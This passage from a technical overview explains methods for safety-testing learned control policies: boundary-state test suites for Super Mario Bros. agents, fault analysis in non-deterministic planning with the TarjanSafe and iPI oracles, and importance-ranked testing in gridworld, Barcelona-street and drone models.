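Loops cause a similar error. For example, Start might have another action that leads to a viewpoint, where the walker can either jump off and crash or return to Start. The viewpoint is not bad, because the walker can return to Start and take the road. But a search that goes to the viewpoint before trying the road finds the crash, then finds that the other action leads to a state it has already visited, and wrongly labels the viewpoint bad.

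*Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search* (Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2016) describes the same difficulty in planning problems. In its example, a truck has too little fuel to deliver two packages. The truck can load a package and then unload it, which leads back to the previous state. A depth-first search that backs out of the loaded state has not yet shown that the goal is unreachable from there, because there might be a solution through the previous state. Backing out proves this only when the state space has no loops. When loops are possible, the paper's algorithm calls a state a dead end only after exploring everything reachable from it.

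Game-playing programs can make this mistake too. *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004) gives an example in which a program stores a position as lost because the moves it examined there only repeat an earlier position. The program later reaches the same position by another path, from which it could win, but it finds the stored loss and stops searching. One remedy is not to store losses that come from repetition, though this slows the search somewhat. The boundary search could use the same rule. A tester can also check a suspicious state by starting a new search for the goal from that state.

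Super Mario Bros. largely avoids these problems. The search uses only two actions, running fast to the right and jumping to the right, so Mario cannot walk back to an earlier position. Each level also has a time limit, and Mario loses a life when time runs out, so there is no equivalent of the hut. If the state includes the remaining time, no state can occur twice and every run ends.

Tappler and colleagues suggest leaving the time out of the state, however, because merging similar states makes the search faster. Without the time, states can form loops again. Suppose Mario hops too low to clear a pipe and lands where he took off. The falling states then lead only to a state the search has already visited, so it treats them as dead ends. It may then mark as a boundary state the point in the hop where Mario could still have jumped higher, although he was never in danger.

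Using only two actions also changes which states count as bad, because the search considers only policies that run or jump to the right. An agent that can also move left might escape from some states classified as bad. The marked states are less affected, because an agent with extra actions can still follow the reference trace out of them.

In 2024, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues described the marked states more cautiously, writing that the failed branches indicate that danger is close and the reference trace suggests that it is avoidable.

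### Three test suites

Software testers often focus on the edges of a program's input range, because programmers often get the limits wrong. If a form accepts ages from 18 to 65, for example, they try 17, 18, 65 and 66. Tappler and colleagues apply this idea to policies. Each test case is a list of actions that the tester plays from the start of the game before handing control to the policy.

Write α for the list of actions in the reference trace, α[1..*d*] for its first *d* actions, and *D* for the set of depths at which the boundary states occur. The simple boundary suite starts the policy in each boundary state:

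ST = { α[1..*d*] : *d* ∈ *D* }.

The interval suite also starts it up to *w* steps before or after each boundary state on the reference trace:

IT(*w*) = { α[1..*d* + *o*] : *d* ∈ *D*, −*w* ≤ *o* ≤ *w* }.

The action-coverage suite goes back *k* steps from each boundary state and then plays every possible sequence of *k* actions. If *A* is the set of actions and the dot means "followed by", the suite is

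AC(*k*) = { α[1..*d* − *k*] · *u* : *d* ∈ *D*, *u* ∈ *A*ᵏ }.

The number of test cases in this suite grows quickly. With ten actions and *k* = 2, each boundary state needs a hundred test cases. On the game's second level, the *k* = 2 suite for the agent with the most actions did not finish in time.

A conventional boundary test tries values on both sides of the limit, including ones the program should reject. The interval suite instead stays on the reference trace to avoid starting the agent in a bad state. The action-coverage suite could still start the agent in a bad state, because its *k* free actions can leave the trace.

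In the mountain example, the reference trace is "road, slow, left", and its boundary states are Path and Fork. The table compares the suites for *w* = 1 and *k* = 1. A perfect policy here is one that achieves the minimum risk in every state.

| Suite | Actions played first | Where the policy starts | Failure rate of a perfect policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | road | Path | 0 |
| | road, slow | Fork | 0 |
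| Interval: the two above and | none | Start | 0 |
| Action coverage | road | Path | 0 |
| | shelter | Hut | 0 |
| | bridge | Bridge | 0.9 |
| | road, slow | Fork | 0 |
| | road, fast | Fork (0.8) or Slide (0.2) | 0.2 |

The interval suite has one more case, "road, slow, left", but it ends in Goal before the policy can act. Tappler and colleagues discard a test case as invalid if playing its actions consistently leads to a terminal state. The rule keeps "road, fast" because Slide is not a terminal state, even though a walker there is certain to crash. Even a perfect policy would therefore fail 22 percent of the runs in the action-coverage suite.

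With *k* = 1, the added action can lead directly to a bad state only if the state before the boundary state is itself a boundary state, as Path is on the mountain. With a larger *k*, the first added action can leave the trace and a later one can lead to a bad state. Tappler and colleagues do not separate these cases from avoidable failures in the failure rates they report for this suite. A tester could separate many of them by searching for a route to the goal from the state where the policy took over.

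The simple and interval suites do not have this problem if the game is deterministic. The rest of the reference trace then leads safely from the starting state to the goal, so the policy could have avoided any failure. If the game is random, the trace proves only that the starting state is not bad, and some failures may still be due to chance.

### The verdict

After the tester has played the chosen actions, the policy picks the next *l* actions. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within these *l* steps and passes otherwise.

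Tappler and colleagues recommend making the test length *l* considerably larger than the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, because otherwise the test may end before the agent's mistake leads to a crash. But in a very long test, the agent may get past the boundary state and die at a later obstacle. The tester would then look for the mistake in the wrong place. In 2024, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues therefore chose *l* so that each test ends before the next boundary state.

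They also replaced the policy's choice with a random action in 1 percent of steps, to test whether a small disturbance would lead to a crash. About a third of 40-step tests would include at least one random action. If a run fails right after one, the random action may have caused the failure, although a more careful policy might have stayed further from danger.

A pass means only that the agent stayed alive for *l* steps. An agent that gets stuck in front of a pipe will pass, although it will never finish the level.

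### What the tests found

Tappler and colleagues tested double deep Q-network agents based on a public tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch. The network takes four recent screen images as input, in small greyscale form, because a single image does not show whether Mario is rising or falling. For each action, it estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate. "Double" refers to a second copy of the network, which helps keep the estimates from becoming too high during training.

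The agents differed in the actions they could take:

- **2-moves:** run fast or jump to the right.
- **basic:** the same, plus running slowly to the right and to the left.
- **right-complex:** the basic actions without running left, plus actions that press up and down. This is the largest set.

Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for agents trained for 80,000 runs of the first level. Tappler and colleagues ran each test 10 times, with a test length of 40 steps.

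Every suite found safety violations in every agent. On the simple suite, the right-complex agent failed in about 38 percent of runs and the 2-moves agent in 10 percent. The right-complex agent failed least at the early boundary states, which it had visited most often in training. The interval suite found failures that the simple suite had missed, for example near the third and fourth boundary states.

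The gap between 10 and 38 percent is too large to be due to chance in the test runs. The level has at least 12 boundary states, so each figure comes from at least 120 runs and has a standard error of less than 5 percentage points. But the gap does not prove that more actions make an agent less safe, because two agents with the same actions can behave differently after training. The search also used the actions of the 2-moves agent, so the tests put every agent into situations that a player with those two actions would reach. Some of these may have been less familiar to the other agents.

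On the second level, all the agents did considerably worse. The level has more boundary states, and even the 2-moves agent, again the safest, failed almost every time at several of them. The reference trace gets past these places using only the two actions available to that agent. Unless the trace depended on luck, the agent could have avoided these failures but had not learned how to deal with the obstacles.

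Simple agents of this kind still lose many games. Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, trained a deep Q-network on a simplified rebuild of the first level, and it won 76.4 percent of its runs. Tests from boundary states can add what this win rate does not show, namely where the agent loses and whether it could have avoided losing.

Ten runs from a single boundary state give only a rough estimate of an agent's failure rate there. If an agent fails each run with probability *q*, it passes all 10 with probability (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when *q* is about 0.26. So an agent that passes all 10 runs may have a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering this limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a failure.

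The paper's appendix shows the effect at the eleventh boundary state, where the simple suite found failures in one of the agents but a larger suite containing the same test case found none. Tappler and colleagues attribute the difference to chance.

### Reward and safety

Tappler and colleagues also compared how often the agents failed with how much reward they earned during the tests. Across all agents, suites and four stages of training, the correlation was −0.7, so agents with more reward usually failed less often. Part of this correlation arises because failing itself lowers reward, since an agent that dies loses points and its run ends. A linear relationship with reward accounts for only about half of the variation in how often agents failed.

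Reward can also be a misleading sign of safety. Among the agents trained for only 20,000 runs, the basic agent was the safest but earned the least reward. This may be because it made little progress and so met fewer dangers, which the verdict rule would count as passing.

The agents earned up to 5 points per step for moving right and lost 25 for dying. Tappler and colleagues suggest that this penalty may have been too small for the right-complex agent. The discount factor used in training supports this. It multiplied the weight of a reward by 0.9 for each step into the future, so the penalty for a death 20 steps ahead counted for only about 3 points, less than the reward for one step of fast running. An agent that dies also loses its later rewards, but those are discounted in the same way.

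In the appendix, Tappler and colleagues tried a different reward. They kept the 25-point penalty but rewarded progress only at the end of each of five segments, with extra points for defeating enemies and collecting power-ups. The total reward was lower, so they expected the penalty to have more influence. After 20,000 runs of training, these agents failed more often than the original ones in all but one comparison. But testing at individual boundary states showed an improvement that an overall failure rate would have hidden. The right-complex agent trained with the new reward was safe at the twelfth boundary state, while the original was not, even though it had trained for longer.

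### Testing performance from varied states

The reference trace covers only a small part of the level, so Tappler and colleagues used fuzzing, a technique that makes many random changes to a working input, to find more varied routes. A genetic algorithm inserted, removed, changed and appended actions, and sometimes joined parts of two traces. Over 50 generations of 50 traces each, it selected for high reward and visits to new states, and kept the best trace from each generation. The tester then played the first 20, 40, 60 or more actions of a randomly chosen trace, let the agent continue from there, and compared the agent's total reward with the trace's. In the early part of the first level, only the 2-moves agent trained for 80,000 runs did better than the traces. On the second level, no agent matched them until very late, after the trace had already taken the agent past several dangerous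 places. The tester doesn't need to know the best possible result to make this comparison. If a trace reliably earns more than the agent from the same state, a better result was possible there, although the agent may have lost points by being slow rather than by dying.

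## Planning problems: proving that a failure was avoidable and finding the decision that caused it

In Super Mario Bros., the reference trace can prove that a failure was avoidable, but only if the game is deterministic and the policy took over on the trace. Problems in automated planning, by contrast, come with a written model that lists the actions available in each state and their possible outcomes. After a failed run, a tester can search this model for a policy that would have been safe. If there is one, the failure was avoidable, and the tester can also find the decision after which safety was no longer guaranteed.

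### Failures that no policy could avoid

In earlier research on testing policies, the tester often controlled the environment, for example the behaviour of other cars, and looked for a sequence of events that ended in a failure. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) object in *Debugging a Policy* that the policy is not to blame if the failure was unavoidable given those events.

They therefore define a bug by comparison with the best policy. The tester first chooses a testing objective, which gives a number *V*^π(*s*) for how well policy π does from state *s*. Write *V*\*(*s*) for the best value that any policy achieves from *s*. Then *s* is a bug in π if

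|*V*^π(*s*) − *V*\*(*s*)| > 0.

If the value is the probability of reaching an unsafe state, then *V*\*(*s*) is the minimum risk and the gap is the excess risk from the mountain example.

The testing objective can differ from the training objective. A driving policy is trained to keep journeys short and avoid collisions, but a tester may check only for collisions, because avoiding them is essential and nobody expects a learned policy to find the fastest route every time.

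To confirm a bug, the tester needs evidence that a better policy exists. Planning researchers have many quick ways to compute optimistic estimates of *V*\*, but Steinmetz and colleagues prove that these do not help. An optimistic estimate may be better than anything a real policy can achieve, so an estimate that beats the tested policy's result doesn't show that a better policy exists. The tester needs a better result that some policy is known to achieve, which usually means finding that policy.

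Proving that a failure was avoidable can be as hard as solving the original problem, so Steinmetz and colleagues use test oracles that confirm some bugs and may miss others. One of their oracles tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the tested policy continue. If one of these runs reaches the goal and the policy alone does not, the starting state is a bug.

They tried this on neural networks trained for planning problems. In some, every action can be undone, so the goal is always reachable and every failure to reach it is a bug. The two-action oracle confirmed 98 percent of these bugs in a transport problem but only 20 percent in VisitAll. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann note in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* that designing good oracles remains a major challenge.

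### Bugs and faults under the worst luck

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, apply the idea to safety in problems with chance. They ignore the probabilities and assume that every action has its worst possible outcome. The value of a policy π is then

- *V*^π(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe,
- *V*^π(*s*) = 0 if *s* is a goal,
- *V*^π(*s*) = max *V*^π(*s′*) over all possible outcomes *s′* of the action π(*s*), otherwise.

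As with the equation for risk, loops can allow several solutions, and the smallest is the right one. The value is 1 if the policy can reach an unsafe state from *s*, however unlikely that is, and 0 otherwise.

The best value *V*\*(*s*) is the minimum of *V*^π(*s*) over all policies. It is 0 for states in *T*, which have a safe policy, and 1 for states in *N*, which have none. A state is therefore a bug if the tested policy can crash from it and some other policy cannot.

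A tester who finds a bug learns only that something goes wrong later in the run. Jain and colleagues point out that if a car accelerates towards a wall, every earlier state on that run is also a bug, including the one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. Steinmetz and colleagues had left finding the harmful decision to future work.

To find the decision that caused a safety failure, Jain and colleagues define a fault. The pair (*s*, π(*s*)) is a fault if *s* has a safe policy but π(*s*) can lead to a state that has none. On the mountain, going fast at Path, going right at Fork and taking the bridge at Start are faults. Crossing at Bridge and letting go in Slide are not faults, because neither state has a safe policy, although braking in Slide would delay the crash.

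The next table shows how bugs and faults differ for four policies.

| Tested policy | Bugs | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| road, slow, right | Start, Path, Fork | right at Fork |
| road, fast, left | Start, Path | fast at Path |
| road, fast, right | Start, Path, Fork | fast at Path, right at Fork |
| bridge at Start, otherwise slow and left | Start | bridge at Start |

A fault does not always lead to a crash. A walker who goes fast at Path still reaches Fork four times out of five. If the walker then goes right, the run contains two faults. When actions have no random outcomes, a run can contain at most one fault, because an agent that has entered *N* can never get back to *T*.

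Steinmetz and colleagues argued against judging decisions one at a time. Their example has two states, and in each the agent can go to the goal or switch to the other state. The agent can switch once and still reach the goal, so neither switch is wrong in itself. But a policy that switches in both states never reaches the goal.

This objection does not apply to safety, because going back and forth within *T* is harmless. An agent that starts in *T* and commits no fault never leaves *T*, whatever the outcomes of its actions. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues prove in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* that if every start state has a safe policy, then a policy is safe exactly when it has no faults in the states it can reach.

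### From a failed run to the decision that caused it

Jain and colleagues' procedure begins with fuzzing, which here means producing runs that end in an unsafe state. The tested policy picks every action, and the tester picks each action's outcome from those the model allows, so the policy could have produced every failing run on its own. In the Mario tests, the tester played the first actions and could put the agent in situations it would never have entered by itself.

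The program steers the run towards danger by estimating how far each possible next state is from an unsafe one. For example, if a truck crashes at position 15 or beyond, the estimate at position 12 is 3. This estimate ignores speed, although a fast truck at position 12 may be in much more danger than a slow one. When several next states are equally close, the program can look more steps ahead until one is closest, which helps because the fast truck soon gets closer to position 15. The program then either takes the closest state or draws one at random, with closer states more likely.

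The tester then needs an oracle to decide which states on the failing run have a safe policy. Jain and colleagues adapted three standard MDP algorithms for this and wrote their own search, TarjanSafe. From a given state, TarjanSafe tries an action and checks each possible outcome recursively. If any outcome has no safe policy, it tries another action. If every action has such an outcome, the state has no safe policy.

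When an outcome leads back to a state that the search is still examining, TarjanSafe provisionally treats that outcome as harmless. A loop is safe if every state on it is safe, so the search confirms a loop as safe only after checking everything the loop depends on. It uses an algorithm by Robert Tarjan to identify groups of states that can all reach one another.

The last stage works backwards along the failing run. Suppose a walker took the bridge and crashed, so the run is Start, Bridge, Slide, Crash. The analysis finds that Slide has no safe policy and stores this result. It then reaches Bridge, whose only action can lead to Slide, so Bridge has no safe policy either. Start does have a safe policy, because the road leads to safety, so taking the bridge was the fault.

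A fault is harder to prove than a bug. One safe alternative is enough to prove a bug, but to prove a fault, the tester must also prove that some outcome of the policy's action has no safe policy, which means ruling out every alternative from that outcome.

### How many decisions would have to change

A policy that needs one different decision to be safe is closer to safety than one that needs a hundred. To measure how close a tested policy π is, Jain and colleagues compare it with a safe alternative π′ and count the steps in a run of π′ at which the two policies choose different actions. A state is *r*-safe if some safe policy differs from π in at most *r* steps on every run of that safe policy from the state.

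The calculation charges 1 for each departure and *r* + 1 for a crash. Write *J*(*s*) for the lowest total cost that a policy can guarantee from *s* under the worst luck. Then *J*(*s*) = *r* + 1 in an unsafe state, *J*(*s*) = 0 in a goal state, and otherwise

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + max over *s′* of *J*(*s′*) ],

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is 0 if *a* is the tested policy's action and 1 if it is not. Again we take the smallest solution. Since a crash alone costs more than *r*, the state is *r*-safe exactly when *J*(*s*) ≤ *r*.

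On the mountain, a safe policy starting from Path has to depart from the policy "road, fast, right" twice, by going slowly and then going left, so Path is 2-safe but not 1-safe. From Start, one departure is enough, because the walker can go to the hut and stay there. The walker then never reaches the goal, but this test covers only safety. That one departure leaves the policy's two faults in place, so a walker who starts from Path would still be in danger.

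According to Jain and colleagues, changing a single decision can fix the policy at a 1-safe state. This is true of any one run, but when chance leads to different branches, each branch may need its own change. Jain and colleagues also tried counting the changes across all branches together, but found that this took a great deal of computation.

Loops cause another difficulty because a departure counts again each time the agent returns to the same state. Suppose a truck shuttles back and forth forever, and the tested policy would drive it off one end of the line. A safe policy might differ from the tested policy in only one state, where it brakes. But it departs from the tested policy every time the truck comes back to that state, so no finite *r* is large enough.

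### What the tests found

Jain and colleagues' test problems included stacking blocks, sliding-tile puzzles, balancing a pole and driving a truck along a line. The truck carries packages, can change its speed by one unit at a time and must not drive past either end. It can drop a package or fail to brake at random. The policies were neural networks. For the newly trained ones, Jain and colleagues chose the best-performing unsafe network, so the results do not show how often trained networks are unsafe.

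The experiments compared five versions of the fuzzing program, running each 1,000 times on every problem. No version found an unsafe run in the block-stacking problems. The control problems, such as balancing a pole, involve no chance after the start, so there were no random outcomes to steer and all five versions behaved identically. In the other problems, steering towards danger found more unsafe runs than picking outcomes at random. The advantage was clearest with unlimited look-ahead, which also took by far the longest.

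The experiments tested the oracles on up to 1,000 states from the failing runs on each problem, with limits of 12 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per state. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state, almost always ran out of memory while still building the set of states. The other algorithms search outwards from the state in question and decided almost every case in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the most effective overall, although one of the adapted MDP algorithms did slightly better on the hardest states with no safe policy.

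Steinmetz and colleagues needed hours to get meaningful results in their tests. They also looked for lower-cost plans to reach the goal, whereas a safety oracle only has to find a way to avoid unsafe states. On many of Jain and colleagues' problems, the search quickly found a safe loop.

Limiting the number of departures did not make bugs faster to confirm, and it missed many of them. Safe loops often include a departure, and a limit rules out those loops. But proving that a state is not 1-safe almost always took much less computation than proving that it has no safe policy at all. Proving that a state is not 1-safe also shows less, since a policy with more departures might still be safe.

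TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 percent of the failing runs, and exactly one in almost all of these. Any failing run that starts in *T* must contain a fault, because it leaves *T*. The remaining 14 percent therefore either started in states with no safe policy or were too hard for the analysis to finish. Jain and colleagues do not separate these two cases, so a run without a detected fault may still contain one.

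### Avoiding exponential time

Schmalz and Jain constructed a family of small problems on which TarjanSafe takes exponential time. The agent starts in *s*₀ and passes through *d* layers of two states each. Every state has one action, which leads at random to either state in the next layer. Both states in the last layer lead to a final state, from which the agent returns to *s*₀. Every state is safe.

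TarjanSafe cannot record this until the end. Whether a state in the first layer is safe depends on whether the final state is safe, which depends on *s*₀, and the search is still examining *s*₀. It therefore stores no result for the states in between and examines them again each time it arrives by a different path. The number of paths doubles with each layer. With 30 layers there are 62 states but more than a billion paths.

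The backward algorithm from the mountain example avoids this by processing each state of *N* only once. But it runs out of memory on large problems because it has to start from all the unsafe states, including those the tested policy would never come near. For example, if a truck is unsafe whenever its position is beyond 15, every combination of speed, packages and other variables at such a position is a separate unsafe state.

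Schmalz and Jain therefore developed iPI, short for improved policy iteration. Policy iteration starts with a complete policy and repeatedly corrects it:

1. Follow the current policy from the state in question through all possible outcomes, visiting each state once.
2. Mark any visited state in which every action can lead to an unsafe or marked state.
3. If the starting state is marked, it has no safe policy. If the policy meets no unsafe or marked state, the policy is safe.
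4. Otherwise, choose actions that avoid the marked states where possible, and repeat.

With the policy "road, slow, right, let go", the first pass visits Start, Path, Fork, Slide and Crash, and marks Slide. At Fork, the algorithm replaces "right" with "left". The second pass meets no unsafe or marked state, so Start has a safe policy, and the algorithm has found it without examining Bridge or Hut.

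Every pass that does not settle the question marks at least one new state, so there can be at most *n* passes, where *n* is the number of states. Let *m* be the number of actions, counted separately for each state, and *b* the largest number of outcomes of any action. One pass takes time of order *bm*, so the whole algorithm takes time of order *bmn* at worst. For the 30-layer problem, *bmn* is 2 · 62 · 62 = 7,688. In the best case, the first guess is a safe policy that visits as few states as possible, and the algorithm only has to check those states. TarjanSafe has the same best case.

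iPI saves further time by building and checking the policy in the same pass. It also stops following an action as soon as it finds an outcome known to have no safe policy. Schmalz and Jain tried three orders for testing the actions, including one that began with the learned policy's preferred action. The order given in the model was the fastest, mainly because the others took extra time to sort or shuffle the actions.

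On larger versions of Jain and colleagues' problems, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well, and iPI solved almost all the cases within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a problem based on the game Flappy Bird. The bird moves up or down, and with each move it may also drift to the right. When it reaches the right edge, it starts again from the left, so a safe policy has to avoid the obstacles forever. For states with a safe policy, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. For states without one, the two took about the same time, because TarjanSafe could establish that no safe policy existed without exploring every path.

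Schmalz and Jain designed Flappy Bird to resemble the layered example, so we cannot infer from it how often TarjanSafe would be slow in practice. But a tester cannot always tell in advance whether a problem has this structure, and iPI protects against the slowdown with little overhead.

### One chance in a billion

Under worst-case reasoning, an outcome with probability one in a billion counts as much as one with probability one half. A state can therefore have no safe policy even though almost anyone would call it safe. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road when a meteorite could hit you.

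Such an outcome can also change which decisions count as faults. If going left at Fork has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to Crash, there is no safe policy from Fork or Path, just as when the chance was one in a million. Taking the road at Start then becomes a fault, since it leads to Path. Going right at Fork is no longer a fault, although it makes a crash certain. The tester would blame a walker who takes the road for that decision alone, whether the walker then goes left or right.

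One of Cascioli and colleagues' test problems shows a milder version of this. A truck that can only move forwards may slip on ice past a package it has to collect. It stays safe only by reaching the goal, which it can no longer do once it has missed the package. No start state therefore has a safe policy, yet a learned policy reached the goal in 88.2 percent of runs on one version of the problem. The analysis found 23 faults in that version, all in states from which a safe policy existed. It could not count any decision the policy made before reaching such a state as a fault, however risky.

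Worst-case reasoning needs no probabilities, which is useful when a tester knows that brakes can fail on ice but not how often. Cascioli and colleagues also argue that if safety is a strict requirement and a safe policy exists, the probabilities do not matter, because any policy that can commit a fault breaks the requirement. Every fault then needs fixing. Where no policy can guarantee safety from the start, they still want the agent to avoid faults wherever it can. For example, a driver on icy roads cannot guarantee safety but should still not run a red light.

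This defence depends on which outcomes the model includes. A tester who leaves the meteorite out of the model has decided that its probability is small enough to ignore. The tester still needs a threshold for rare events, but applies it when writing the model instead of when judging the policy.

Cascioli and colleagues suggest setting an explicit upper bound on the probability of failure. A fault would then be a decision after which the agent can no longer keep its risk within the bound. With a bound of 1 percent, the one-in-a-billion crash at Fork would not matter, and going right there would again be a fault. They leave extending fault analysis to such bounds for future work. One difficulty is how to treat a decision like going fast at Path when the bound is 30 percent. Its risk is only 20 percent, but one of its outcomes makes a crash certain.

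Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group similar states and check whether a neural policy's risk can exceed a chosen bound. Trying different bounds can also narrow down the risk itself. But the method does not compare the policy with the best alternative, so with a bound of 1 percent, even the best policy would fail the check from Bridge, where the minimum risk is 90 percent.

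## Gridworld, drone and skiing: testing first where the choice of action matters most

Boundary states and faults depend only on which outcomes are possible. A tester who also knows how likely each outcome is can calculate how much each decision affects safety and test the most important decisions first. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a testing procedure based on this idea. The procedure needs the full MDP, including its probabilities, and gives a verdict on the policy for every state in the model.

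### How much a choice can cost

The safety of a policy from a state *s* is the probability that it never reaches an unsafe state. The optimistic estimate *O*(*s*) is the highest safety any policy achieves from *s*, which is 1 minus the minimum risk. The pessimistic estimate is the lowest safety, which is 1 minus the maximum risk. The tested policy's safety lies between the two.

After the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the highest safety it can still achieve is

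*O*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *O*(*s′*).

The importance rank of a state is the largest difference that the choice of action makes to this number:

rank(*s*) = max over *a* of *O*(*s*, *a*) − min over *a* of *O*(*s*, *a*).

On the icy mountain, this gives the following ranks.

| State | Highest safety after each action | Rank | Boundary state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | left 1, right 0 | 1 | yes |
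| Start | road 1, shelter 1, bridge 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Path | slow 1, fast 0.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| Bridge | cross 0.1 | 0 | yes |
| Hut | stay 1 | 0 | |
| Slide | brake 0, let go 0 | 0 | |

The ranking corrects the two problems with testing only from boundary states. Bridge gets a rank of 0 because the walker has no choice there, and Start comes second even though it is not a boundary state. Path and Fork are both boundary states, but a wrong choice does five times as much harm at Fork.

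A state's rank cannot exceed *O*(*s*), so a state with a rank of 0.8 has a policy that is at least 80 percent safe. Hopeless states therefore drop to the bottom of the list automatically. Tiny probabilities also have little effect on the ranks. A one-in-a-million chance of braking successfully in Slide replaced all three boundary states with Slide, but it changes the ranks of Start, Path and Fork by less than 0.00001.

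In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021) had already ranked states by the importance of a policy's decisions, using statistics instead of a model. They conjectured that only a few of a policy's decisions do better than a simple default action. Pranger and colleagues compute the ranks from the model, so the first ranking is the same for every policy.

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use a threshold instead of a ranking. They call a state critical if some of its actions keep the risk within a chosen limit and others do not, and dangerous if none do. With a limit of 10 percent, Start, Path and Fork are critical, while Bridge and Slide are dangerous. With a limit of 30 percent, Path is safe, because even going fast carries a risk of only 20 percent. Rieder and colleagues use these categories to explain to people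 why a shield, a component that blocks risky actions, has intervened.

### Ask, fix the answer and recompute

The tester chooses a required level of safety and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, and as failing if its optimistic estimate falls short of it.
3. Stop if the two estimates are close together in every state.
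4. Otherwise, rank the states and query the policy in the highest-ranked ones.
5. In those states, delete every action that the policy did not choose, and return to step 1.

Querying the network means giving it a state and reading its action. The agent does not have to run, because the model specifies the action's consequences.

The table shows estimates for the careless policy that chooses the road, goes fast at Path and goes left at Fork, with one state queried per round. Each cell gives the pessimistic and the optimistic estimate.

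| Latest answer | Start | Path | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Fork: left | 0.1 and 1 | 0.8 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Start: road | 0.8 and 1 | 0.8 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Path: fast | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1 and 1 |

If the required safety is 75 percent, all three states pass after two queries. The tester does not need to query the policy at Path, because even the worse action there is safe enough. The procedure can verify a state without querying the policy everywhere because its pessimistic estimate assumes the worst action in every state not yet queried. If the requirement is 90 percent, the tester needs the third query, and Start and Path fail.

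The estimates can only move towards each other. Deleting actions leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best remaining policy cannot get better and the worst cannot get worse. Once every state has a single action left, only the tested policy remains and the estimates are equal.

They often meet sooner. If every rank is 0, no choice of action reduces safety, so the worst policy is as safe as the best. The same reasoning doesn't work for reaching a goal, because a policy that delays forever can stay safe but never reaches the goal.

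After the first round, the ranks also depend on the actions the policy chose in earlier tests. Suppose the policy goes right at Fork. Both actions at Path then lead to a crash, so Path fails and its rank falls to 0. The rank of Start rises from 0.9 to 1, because taking the road now always ends in a crash. The set of failing states grows backwards from the crash as testing continues.

However, the procedure does not find every fault. If the same policy also goes fast at Path, the tester will not discover this, because the decision at Fork has already determined the verdict on Path. Someone who corrects only the decision at Fork has to run the procedure again to find the mistake at Path.

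The procedure separates avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. States that fail before the first query are those from which no policy meets the requirement, and any later failure results from the policy's answers.

This division depends on the required level of safety. If the requirement is 95 percent and the best policy is only 94 percent safe from some state, that state counts as an unavoidable failure even if the tested policy always crashes from it. The tester can measure this gap, the policy's excess risk, by subtracting the final estimate from the first optimistic estimate.

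### Gridworld: 33 queries for 196 states

Pranger and colleagues first tested an agent on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with slippery tiles around lava. An agent that steps forward from a slippery tile reaches the cell ahead only one time in three, and otherwise slips sideways or diagonally. It can face four directions, so the model has 196 states. The agent had to stay out of the lava with probability 1.

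One neural network was trained from a single starting state. The procedure classified all 196 states after 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. With the same model but queries in random order, it had to query almost every state. A second network, trained from random starting states, was found after one round of testing to pass in every state where passing was possible. These results fit the suspicion that policies do worst in states they rarely encountered in training.

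Pranger and colleagues do not say how many of the 51 failures were avoidable. By their description, the agent can stand still and slips only when it moves forward, so every state outside the lava has a safe policy. Each lava cell accounts for four states, one per direction, and 51 is not a multiple of four, so at least three of the failures were avoidable.

They also ran random tests, which started the agent in random states and let it take 10 steps, but these found only a few of the failing states. The comparison is a little uneven, because a state fails the procedure if the agent has any chance of ever entering the lava, while a random test fails only if the agent enters it within 10 steps.

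Saving queries matters little in a model this small. When the order was random, the queries took 0.41 seconds in total, so the tester could have collected every answer first and computed the policy's safety once. A tool called COOL-MC does much the same from a given start state. It queries the policy in every state the policy can reach and builds a model of the policy's behaviour from the answers, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains. The result is exact, but it doesn't cover states the policy cannot reach from that start.

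The procedure can also rank choices by their effect on reward. Pranger and colleagues modelled part of Barcelona as a grid with 426 states and one-way streets, and trained agents to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps. Only decisions at crossings mattered, so only those needed queries. One policy took wrong turns at several crossings and could not arrive in time. Random testing with 2,000 queries found only about 13 states from which the policy failed.

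### Drone: which failures were avoidable

In the next experiment, a drone had to reach a goal without hitting a building or leaving the permitted area. The model had 25,517 states, and the required safety was 95 percent. Badings and colleagues had computed the five policies with safety in mind, one for each level of wind noise.

At the three lower noise levels, every policy was safe wherever safety was possible. At a noise level of 0.75, the procedure found 15 states from which the policy failed the safety requirement although another policy would have met it. At 1.0, the highest level, it found 775 such states, about 3 percent of the model's states. Some of these failures may be trade-offs rather than mistakes, because the tested policy also has to get the drone to its goal, while the comparison policy only has to avoid accidents.

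Random testing, by contrast, produced about 613 failed tests at noise level 0.75, with 50,000 queries and at most three steps per test. This budget allows about 17,000 three-step tests. If the starting states were spread evenly, only about 10 of those tests began in one of the 15 avoidably unsafe states. Even if every test had ended after one step, the number would have been about 30.

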